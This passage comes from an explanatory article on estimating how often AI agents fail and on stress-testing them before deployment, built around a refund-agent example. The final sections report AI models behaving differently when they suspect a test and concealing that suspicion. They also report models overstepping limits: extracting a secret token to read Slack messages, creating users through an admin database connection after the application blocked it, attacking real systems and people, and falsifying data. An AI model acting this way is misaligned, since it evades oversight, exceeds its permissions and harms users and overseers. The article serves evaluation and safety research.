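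Different requests can also fail for the same reason, because they share a model and a prompt. If the prompt misstates the refund window, the agent will get every request near the deadline wrong. A random sample of a whole year's requests would still give a fair estimate of how often this happens. A sample of 300,000 requests from a quiet week in June might include no such cases, and it would be a poor basis for estimating how often the agent will fail on January's returns.

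Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found strong clustering of this sort in school mathematics problems. They made about 100,000 variants of each problem by changing its names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from variants with the fraction 2/7. In one of these, the model had to calculate 2/7 of 84 and answered 12 instead of 24. Two other models each had a problem on which a single value accounted for more than 80% of failures. A test set that omitted those values would have missed most of these failures.

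The failures remained even though Kim and colleagues ran each variant many times and took the majority answer. Majority voting removes occasional slips, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time. The same problem arises if the shop has a second copy of the model check each refund. Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the checker misses 1% of bad refunds. If their errors were independent, only one refund in 10,000 would be wrong and go unnoticed. But if both copies misread the policy in the same way, the checker will approve most of the agent's mistakes, and the rate of unnoticed errors will stay near 1%.

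### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, separate three tasks that testers often treat as one. Falsification means finding any failure. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure most likely to occur in use. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system will fail overall.

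A runway detector that misses the runway on a 7-degree descent has failed, but pilots rarely descend so steeply. A miss at 3 degrees, a normal angle, is more urgent to fix. Neither result gives the detector's failure probability, which depends on all the conditions in which it fails and how common each one is.

Searches for harmful prompts usually only find inputs that make a model fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding such an input doesn't establish how often the model fails.

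### Correcting for a targeted search

Suppose glare occurs in 1% of approaches, and a runway detector fails on 20% of approaches with glare and 0.1% of those without. Its overall failure probability is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299

or about 0.3%. At an airport where glare occurs in 5% of approaches, it is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095

or about 1.1%. The same detector fails more than three times as often there, so a failure probability means little unless the tester states how common each condition is.

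A tester who doesn't know the 20% and 0.1% figures might simulate 2,000 approaches, half of them with glare. On average, the detector would fail on 200 of the approaches with glare and one of those without, which is 201 failures in 2,000, or 10%. This is more than thirty times the true rate because glare is fifty times as common in the simulation as in reality.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight, equal to how often its condition occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in the test. With glare, the weight is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Without glare, it is 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The corrected estimate is

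(200 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 2,000 = 0.00299

which is the true rate. For the airport with more glare, the weights become 0.1 and 1.9, and the same 201 failures give 0.01095. The tester doesn't have to simulate any more approaches.

The general formula for n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

where x is the condition in a test, p(x) is how likely it is in use, q(x) is how likely the tester was to choose it, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

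A failure with a large weight can make the estimate unstable. Here, one failure without glare counts as much as 99 failures with it. The estimate would be 0.2% if the tester saw no failures without glare, and 0.5% if the tester saw three. Splitting the tests equally between glare and no glare is therefore only slightly more precise than choosing 2,000 approaches at random, with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points compared with 0.12. Putting about 11% of the tests in glare would reduce the standard error to 0.08. Importance sampling helps much more when nearly all failures occur under the rare conditions.

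The shop can likewise test payment timeouts far more often than they occur, then weight the failures by how often timeouts appear in its own logs.

### Bayesian safety validation on a runway detector

In the glare example, the tester already suspected that glare was the problem. Moss and colleagues propose a method, Bayesian safety validation, that finds the troublesome conditions during testing. They applied it to a prototype neural network that detects runways in images from the flight simulator X-Plane.

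They varied the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They also specified how likely each value was in use, with angles clustered around 3 degrees and short distances more likely than long ones. A failure meant the detector missed the runway.

Simulating every combination would take too long, so the method builds a surrogate, a quick statistical model of where the detector fails. From the tests so far, the surrogate predicts the chance of failure at any angle and distance, along with how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar conditions usually give similar results. In each round, the method uses three rules to choose three new tests:

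- Test where the surrogate is most uncertain, to find failures in unexplored conditions.
- Test where the predicted chance of failure is near 50%, to locate the boundary between success and failure.
- Pick a condition at random from those where the surrogate predicts failure, choosing common conditions more often.

The rules for uncertainty and for the boundary also favour common conditions at first, but this preference fades so that the search eventually covers unusual ones too. After each round, the method updates the surrogate with the new results.

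To estimate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues ran the finished surrogate on a grid of 250,000 combinations of angle and distance. They weighted each combination by how likely it was to occur in use, then added up the weights of those where the surrogate predicted failure.

The detector failed in 571 of 999 tests (57%), but its estimated failure probability was only 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Sampling conditions at random according to their likelihood would have produced about six failures in 999 tests, too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 1.3%.

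The 57% measures how well the search found failures. A search restricted to the worst conditions could have raised it to nearly 100% without any change to the detector. For the same reason, a developer can't compare two versions of a system by counting the failures a targeted search finds. If the search finds more failures in the new version, the new version may be worse, or the search may have found its weak spots sooner.

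Finding more failures doesn't always improve the estimate either. Moss and colleagues tried each rule separately on an artificial problem with two failure regions and a known failure probability, using 90 tests each time.

| Rules used | Tests that ended in failure | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
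| All three | 30% | 4% |

The rule that sampled predicted failures found the most failures, but its estimate was off by 22%. The rule that tested only where the surrogate was uncertain gave a much better estimate but found few failures. Using all three rules gave the smallest error and found many more failures than the uncertainty rule alone.

Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so the researchers couldn't check the 0.58% estimate. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on how likely they assumed each angle and distance to be, and suggest using recorded flights to improve those assumptions. It applies to a single image from a random point on the approach. The detector processes many images during a landing, and if it misses the runway in one, it may find it in the next. The researchers didn't vary fog or glare.

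Bayesian safety validation could help test agents when the conditions are numbers, such as the length of a timeout or the number of earlier messages. It can also handle systems that sometimes fail and sometimes succeed under the same conditions, as Moss and colleagues showed on a simple simulated navigation task. It would be hard to apply to the wording of requests, because the surrogate needs a measure of similarity that predicts which requests will give similar results.

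### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since they may answer billions of requests after a test of a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. A prompt that produces a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers measured this chance, p, for each prompt in the test and used the highest values to predict the highest p among many more prompts.

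They first convert p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for large ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. Suppose one prompt in ten scores above −2, which corresponds to a 0.06% chance of harmful output, and one in 100 scores above −1, or 6.6%. The line then predicts that one prompt in 1,000 will score above 0, which means a 37% chance.

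Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words.

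The forecast also requires the test to contain the same kinds of prompts as real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably not contain it, while ten billion requests would contain about 100. If such prompts are much riskier than the rest, the line fitted to the test will be too low. They tested eleven language models on real prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for every model. They propose training models to make the worst failures easier to forecast, and this greatly reduced the forecast error in their main experiments.

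Other researchers measure p directly with importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

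Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in seven million to one in 700 with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore unreliable for other wordings of the same request.

When failures are this rare, grading mistakes can also outnumber them. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, and a judge model flagged at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if Llama never gave a harmful one. The researchers acknowledge that their judge makes mistakes.

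Two studies estimated the probability of rarer events. Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the effect of a model's safety training to make failures common, then used the results to estimate the normal rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. Yang and colleagues retrained a model to produce a chosen event more often and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For most events, they chose the appearance of a particular word or part of a word, because they could calculate its true probability for comparison.

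### Whether these methods work for agents

None of these studies tested a tool-using agent over a whole episode. Jones and colleagues forecast "misaligned actions", but their model only chose between two answers to a question, and they warn that it may act differently in a more open setting. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a program that learned to cross a grid while avoiding traps. They believe this was the first use of the forecasting method outside language models. Angell and colleagues leave agents to future work. Yang and colleagues cite the danger of an agent deleting a production database, but their experiments used two small models that wrote at most 50 tokens.

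Longer episodes make importance sampling harder because an episode's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token 1% more likely than the original does, a 50-token text becomes 1.6 times as likely, and a 5,000-token text about 4 × 10²¹ times as likely. In practice the differences partly cancel out, but the weights still tend to become more uneven as the text gets longer, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. These methods also need access to the model's parameters or its token probabilities, which a shop that rents a model through a provider may not have.

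The method Kim and colleagues used on mathematics problems needs only the model's answers. It learns which values cause failures, tests those more often, and then reweights the results as in the glare example. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than random testing. A shop could try it on requests built from a template, varying the price, the number of days since purchase and the number of timeouts. The resulting estimate would cover only the values in that template.

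## What an agent should do outside its tested conditions

No test covers every condition an agent will meet, so developers have to decide what the agent should do when something unexpected happens. They usually aim for graceful degradation, which means that performance declines gradually and safely as conditions worsen. An accuracy score doesn't measure whether an agent does this.

An agent can lose more accuracy than another and still degrade more gracefully. Suppose the shop's order database starts mixing up customers' records. Of 100 refund requests, agent A completes 70 and passes 30 to staff. Agent B completes 95 and pays the wrong customer in the other five. If each request that staff handle costs $5 of their time, A's handovers cost $150, while B's five misdirected refunds of $40 each cost $200. The shop also still owes the five correct customers their refunds, and nobody knows about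 B's mistakes until a customer complains.

Aviation engineers also distinguish between systems that advise and systems that act. Balduzzi and colleagues rated how dangerous each possible failure of Daedalean's landing system would be, both for a version that advises a pilot and for one that lands the aircraft itself.

| Failure | Advises a pilot | Lands the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, and the system reports it | Minor | Minor |
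| No guidance, unreported | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, and the system reports it | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, unreported | Major | Catastrophic |

A pilot will notice missing guidance and can land by eye, but undetected wrong guidance in an autonomous landing could fly the aircraft into the ground. The minor ratings for the autonomous version assume that it has another way to land. Similarly, stopping is safe for an agent only if somebody takes over the case and the agent hasn't left it half done. Some agents in *AgentAbstain* stopped too late, after cancelling a flight but before finding a new one.

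To fall back safely, a system has to detect that something is wrong, decide how to respond, and carry out the response. It can fail at any of these steps.

### How the landing system rejects unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input lies outside the conditions a system was built or tested for. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call checking that inputs fit the expected distribution an essential condition for any guarantee about new data. Daedalean's design does this in several steps:

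1. Ordinary software uses a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors to check that the aircraft is where the system is meant to work. It also checks properties of the image such as brightness, contrast and sharpness.
2. The first neural network finds a possible runway, and the software crops the image around it.
3. Four copies of the second network, trained from different random starting values, each estimate the runway's outline and the uncertainty of that estimate.
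4. The software combines these into one score. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the image.

For a single measurement, the combined uncertainty is

V = (average of the copies' own variances) + (variance between their estimates)

Suppose each copy reports a variance of 1. If they estimate an angle in the image as 50, 51, 49 and 50 degrees, V is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the crop shows a river and they answer 20, 50, 80 and 50 degrees, V is 1 + 450 = 451. The method uses underspecification, since copies that agree on familiar images may disagree on unfamiliar ones. It fails if all four copies confidently make the same mistake.

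Balduzzi and colleagues tested the score on images of runways and on false detections collected in flight. The table gives each threshold as a multiple of the score that 99% of training images stay below.

| Threshold | Runway images accepted | Accepted images that showed a runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

The paper defines the two measures the other way round, but only this reading fits the numbers, because a higher threshold lets more images through. The paper sets the threshold at 0.66, which rejects 3.6% of real runways. The rejected examples it shows are very far away, very close or hard to see, so a stricter threshold would shorten the distance at which the system works.

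The system also compares images over time, displaying a runway only after several detections and dropping it after several misses in a row. If the detector misses a visible runway in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of dropping the runway during five minutes is 1.6% if the system drops it after five straight misses, and about one in six million if it drops it after ten. The real chance is probably higher. Errors in the second network's measurements stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames, and the detector's misses may cluster in the same way.

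A Kalman filter then smooths the position estimate. It predicts where the aircraft should be from its earlier movement, then combines the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. For a single distance, the rule is

estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

where σₚ and σₘ are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is 1,000 metres, give or take 10, and the measurement is 1,060, give or take 30, then K is 0.1 and the estimate is 1,006 metres. In simulated approaches, the filter removed the large outliers in the raw estimates. The system can also withhold guidance when the filter's own uncertainty is too high.

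The system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance on one approach in the flight tests, when this detector was switched off. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version, with the detector, easily recognises this situation and gives no guidance.

### Responses open to an agent

The landing system's main fallback is to give no guidance. An agent has more options, and each can do harm in the wrong situation.

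| Response | When it is right | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault is probably temporary and repeating the action is harmless | The first payment may have gone through |
| Check another source | A result is uncertain or looks wrong | Both sources may copy the same faulty record |
| Ask the user | The user has the missing detail or must approve the action | The user can't know whether a payment went through |
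| Hand over to staff | The case needs authority or judgement that the agent lacks | Staff may repeat steps if they don't get a record of them |
| Undo | The agent has made a mistake that it can reverse | The reversal may fail too |
| Stop | No safe way to continue remains | The agent may leave the task half done |

An agent often needs to respond to a failure in several steps. After a payment timeout, it should check whether the money left the account, retry only if it didn't, and hand the case over if it can't find out. Error messages can help it choose between retrying, as after "service temporarily unavailable", and finding another way to do the task, as after "tool permanently removed".

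### When a tool returns a false result

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called ToolMaze to measure how well agents recover from tool faults. Each of its 400 tasks needs at least five calls to simulated tools, for example to look up a share price and convert it to euros. A faulty tool returns either an error message or a false result with no warning, and the fault either persists or disappears when the agent calls the tool again. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another way to complete the task, or stops when there is no other way. The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models that were warned in their instructions that tools might fail.

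| | Fault disappears on retry | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| False result without an error | 28% | 18% |

When the fault was temporary, calling the tool again would have fixed it in either row. The 54-point difference therefore suggests that agents often didn't realise they needed to retry. Zhu and colleagues designed the false results to be detectable by common sense. Examples included negative prices and a count of ten items beside an empty list.

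Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, 49% after a temporary error message, and 6% after a temporary false result. The warning raised completion to 76% after the error message and 28% after the false result.

Agents were also bad at stopping. On tasks with no alternative route, the right response to a persistent error message was to stop and report it, but without the warning every model did this less than 20% of the time. With the warning, GPT-5.5 did so 86% of the time and GLM-5.1 only 21%. One model detected that a date tool kept returning corrupted data but called the next tool instead of stopping.

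A flaw in ToolMaze's software makes the exact rates less certain. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the software ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the record, so the model could proceed as if the other calls had run.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents detect a faulty tool result separately from how often they recover from it. Six models worked on 24 tasks in which one tool call returned either an error message or a believable wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the simulated services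 produced errors of their own, so wrong values raised the rate by 32 percentage points. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their plans more often, but their recovery rate was not significantly different.

False results are harder to detect because the agent has to compare them with something else. If the shop's database lists a kettle at −$40, the agent can tell that the price is impossible, but $60 for a $40 kettle looks normal. The agent could find that mistake only by checking another source, such as the card payment, and it has no particular reason to do so.

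This may also explain why Kraishan found no improvement from a prompt asking agents to check each result, while the warning in ToolMaze helped. The false results agents received in ToolMaze were visibly wrong, and the prompt described what to look for and when to stop. For believable errors, the shop would do better to have its software compare every refund with the original card payment.

### When the request leaves something out

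Sometimes the tools work but the user hasn't supplied enough information. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't settle what the agent should do. If a customer who has bought only one kettle writes "Refund my kettle", the agent doesn't need to ask which one.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and scaffold on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in total. It gave the agents each task in full, then with one part made ambiguous or left out: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits).

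When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed all the constraints fell by 73 points.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped in runs where an agent asked a question. They replaced the result of each such run with the same agent's average on the full task. For example, if agents ask in 30% of runs, and full information would raise success in those runs from 10% to 60%, the gain is 0.3 × 50, or 15 percentage points. They found that answers could help agents complete unfinished work but would prevent few of the rule violations. This is probably because an agent can tell when it doesn't know what to produce, but has no obvious sign that it is missing a rule.

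Agents are marked down even for breaking rules that nobody gave them, because the harm to the user is the same. The result is another reason to enforce important rules in the tools. The estimate also assumes that users give complete answers and that agents use them well. *LHAW* (2026) tests this more directly by giving agents a tool to ask questions and get answers based on the original request.

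How often agents asked questions varied more between scaffolds than between models, so a developer may be able to adjust how often an agent asks by changing the scaffold and keeping the same model.

### Acting only when confident

An agent can also use its confidence to decide which requests to attempt. Suppose the shop's agent estimates its chance of success before each payment. Over 1,000 requests, it reports 99% confidence on 500, 95% on 300, 80% on 150 and 40% on 50. If it is perfectly calibrated and attempts them all, it fails on 5, 15, 30 and 30 of these, respectively. The table shows what happens if it instead hands over every request below a chosen confidence. Coverage is the share of requests it attempts, and risk is the share of attempted requests that fail.

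| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Failures | Risk | Handed over needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 95% | 50 | 5.3% | 20 |
| 95% | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 140 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 425 |

The last column counts requests that the agent would have handled correctly. Each increase in the threshold prevents fewer failures per handover than the one before. The first 50 handovers prevent 30 failures, while the last 300 prevent only 15.

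The best threshold for handing over a request depends on what a failure costs. If a handover costs $5 and a failed refund costs $50, the shop saves money by handing over any request with more than a 10% chance of failure. If a failure could cost $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and an ordinary test is far too small to show that the agent's confidence is accurate to that level.

Suppose another agent reports 92% confidence on every request and succeeds on 920 of 1,000. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between requests. Any confidence threshold accepts all of them or none, and if the shop hands over half at random, the agent still fails on 8% of the rest. On the Princeton study's scale for discrimination, the first agent scores 0.86 and this one scores 0.5. The most accurate agent in that study scored only slightly higher than 0.5.

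Even if an agent's confidence scores separate its right decisions from its wrong ones well on familiar requests, they may not do so in new conditions. For example, an agent with an outdated returns policy could be 99% confident in every refund decision it gets wrong.

### Limiting needless stops

An agent that stops whenever it is in doubt is safe but of little use. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't reward an agent for correctly stopping on an impossible task, but it doesn't add such a reward because that could encourage agents to stop too soon. In ToolMaze, the warning that made GPT-5.5 much better at stopping may have had this effect. On one group of tasks that had alternative routes, the model's rate of recovery from persistent errors fell from 11% to 5% with the warning. The difference is only about six episodes in 100, so it could be chance.

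False alarms are a bigger problem when real faults are rare. Suppose one request in 100 involves a wrong value, and the agent stops whenever it reports a problem. At the rates Kraishan measured, it would stop on about 271 of 1,000 requests, and only six of those would involve a wrong value. Some of the other stops might be for real problems of a different kind, but many would be needless.

The shop can reduce this burden by having the agent first check a second source whenever something looks odd. Most false alarms then require only one extra tool call, and only the unresolved cases reach staff.

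A requirement can then limit both kinds of error, as the rule for ambiguous requests in the shop's table does with needless questions:

> The agent shall make a wrong payment on at most 1% of requests. It shall stop, ask or hand over on at most 5% of the requests that it could have completed correctly.

The shop can find out which stops were unnecessary by recording each decision to stop and then having the agent finish the task on a copy of the database.

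If all the failures in the confidence example are wrong payments, no threshold meets this requirement. With a minimum confidence of 80%, the agent makes wrong payments on 5% of requests and needlessly hands over 2% of those it could have completed. At 95% the figures are 2% and 15%, and at 99% they are 0.5% and 46%. Raising the threshold reduces wrong payments but increases needless handovers, so the shop would have to improve the agent, get a better measure of its confidence, or add checks to the payment tool.

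The shop also has to plan for times when the agent is right to stop on many requests at once. If the order database fails, the agent may be right to hand every request that day to staff, but staff who normally handle 50 can't handle 1,000. The agent then needs a fallback that doesn't depend on staff being free, such as saving each request and telling the customer when to expect a reply.

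## From test results to deployment

A stress test is also a sample, limited to conditions that testers thought of and could reproduce, so it may resemble real use no better than an ordinary test does. If the shop's refund agent meets every requirement in its table, the shop knows how the agent handles the timeouts and vague messages that the testers staged. The shop still has to find out how closely those resemble what its payment service and customers produce, and whether the agent would behave the same way outside a test.

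### What a staged test leaves out

Testers often have a language model play the customer, as τ-bench does. A simulated customer may answer every question immediately and in full, while a real one may reply two days later with the wrong order number, or not at all. Suppose the agent asks a question on 20% of requests. If 95% of simulated customers give a useful answer but only 70% of real ones do, 1% of all requests will get stuck at this step in the test and 6% in deployment. The shop can check for this difference by comparing simulated conversations with its records of real ones.

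Simulated tools can be unrealistic as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which other language models simulated every tool. Astra sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation, which gave it evidence that its actions had no real effects.

Conditions also change after release. Customers may learn which phrases get a quick refund and start using them. The model can change too, even if its name stays the same. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from versions updated since launch. A shop that rents a model by name may therefore be running a different version from the one it tested.

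### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The measured rate depends heavily on the test and on what testers count. The Astra system card reports one rate for past coding tasks that OpenAI replayed and higher rates from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested the model for deception and sabotage. Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, comes from tools that inspect the model's internal state. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, gives the UK institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6.

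| Model and test | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | Suspicion in its written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests | Suspicion in its written reasoning | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, behavioural audit | Internal signs that awareness affected a choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK institute's tests | Correct identification of a test | 80% |
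| Claude Opus 4.6, UK institute's tests | Disclosure that it suspected a test | 2.3% |

The two rates for Opus 4.6 suggest that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words. Counts of test recognition based on written reasoning are therefore probably too low.

These rates don't measure how often a model suspects a test during ordinary work, because most come from unusual scenarios. The rate was only 0.76% in the original traffic behind OpenAI's replayed tasks, though that traffic came from several models.

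A high rate of test awareness also does not show that the model behaves differently in use. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of awareness on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Other experiments suggest that models tend to behave better when they think someone is testing them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it less common.

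How much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested can differ a lot between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task built to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task and one added line, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

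This could lead the shop to underestimate how often its agent breaks a rule. Suppose the agent does so in 10% of episodes it takes to be real and 2% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in half of the test episodes and 1% of real ones, the measured rate is 6%, while the rate in real use is 9.9%. The shop could exclude every test episode in which the agent voiced suspicion, but this recovers the 10% figure only if the agent always voices its suspicion and the remaining episodes are otherwise typical.

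Some developers have declined to rely on such tests. Anthropic withheld full results from one group of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said that it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised many others without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo was also cautious about its tests of Astra. The model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model was highly aware of being tested and Apollo had tested it for just three days.

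*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task during one of the UK institute's security tests. When the researchers repeated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These results make it harder for a developer to argue that the model misbehaved only because it knew that nothing was real.

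### Replaying past tasks

Developers can make a test more realistic by building it from real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

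Astra received 34 flags at level 3, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

The replay also uncovered failures that a list of requirements might easily omit. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission. In another case, an application blocked Astra from adding test users, so Astra created them directly in the database through an administrative connection.

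To see how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and the replayed version of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. That is fairly close, but other differences from deployment remain:

- Astra continued conversations that other models had conducted. The replay can't show what trouble it would have got into earlier in the task.
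- The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI warns that outside customers' work differs, and treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.
- The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra puts less incriminating information there than Sol does, so some of the fall from 73 to 34 could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

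OpenAI also compared the models on tasks where neither expressed suspicion of a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. Expressed suspicion is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but the comparison doesn't account for unexpressed suspicion.

The shop could replay last year's refund requests on a copy of its database. It would learn a good deal about how the agent handles requests that contain all the necessary details. But if the agent asks a question that staff never asked, the records contain no answer, and the shop has to go back to simulating the customer.

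### Shadow running and limited release

The shop can also run the agent beside its staff without letting it act, which engineers call shadow mode. The agent receives each new request and records what it would do, while a clerk handles the customer. Suppose the two disagree on 140 of 2,000 requests, and a senior clerk finds the agent wrong on 90 of those. Its error rate is at least 4.5%. The true rate may be higher, because the agent and the first clerk may have made some of the same mistakes. The senior clerk should therefore also read a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

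In shadow mode, the agent receives current requests, and its errors don't affect customers. But it never sees the results of its own actions, and no customer reads its replies. To test how the agent responds to those results and how customers respond to its replies, the shop has to let it handle some requests itself.

If the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and gives the agent a random 5%, the agent handles 50 real requests a day. If it makes no wrong payments, the shop can rule out a wrong-payment rate of 1% with 95% confidence after about six days, and a rate of 0.1% after about 60 days. The shop has to choose the requests at random, because an agent that receives only the simple ones will look better than it is.

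OpenAI released Astra in stages inside the company. The model first had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and reports honestly. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent.

### Monitoring and retesting

OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool use during this period with a system that alerts people who can stop the work. It has since added similar monitoring for outside customers' tool use.

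A monitor can find problems only in the transcripts it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, including the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

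The shop needs a much smaller check. Suppose staff review a random 200 of the agent's payments each week and normally find about two wrong. If the shop pauses the agent whenever they find six or more, it can expect less than one unnecessary pause a year. If the share of wrong payments rises to 5%, staff have a 94% chance of noticing in the first week. A rise from 1% to only 2% would usually take much longer to detect.

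The agent needs new tests before it is redeployed after any change to its model, prompt or tools, because the old results came from a different agent. Adding a sentence about gift orders to the prompt, for example, might change how the agent responds to timeouts. The shop can run the old and new versions on the same requests, both normal and perturbed, and compare the results for each request. It should also ask its model provider to keep the model version fixed, or at least to announce changes.

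### An assurance case for the refund agent

The shop now has several kinds of evidence, but none is sufficient alone. An assurance case combines them into one argument. It states a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and findings that would defeat the argument.

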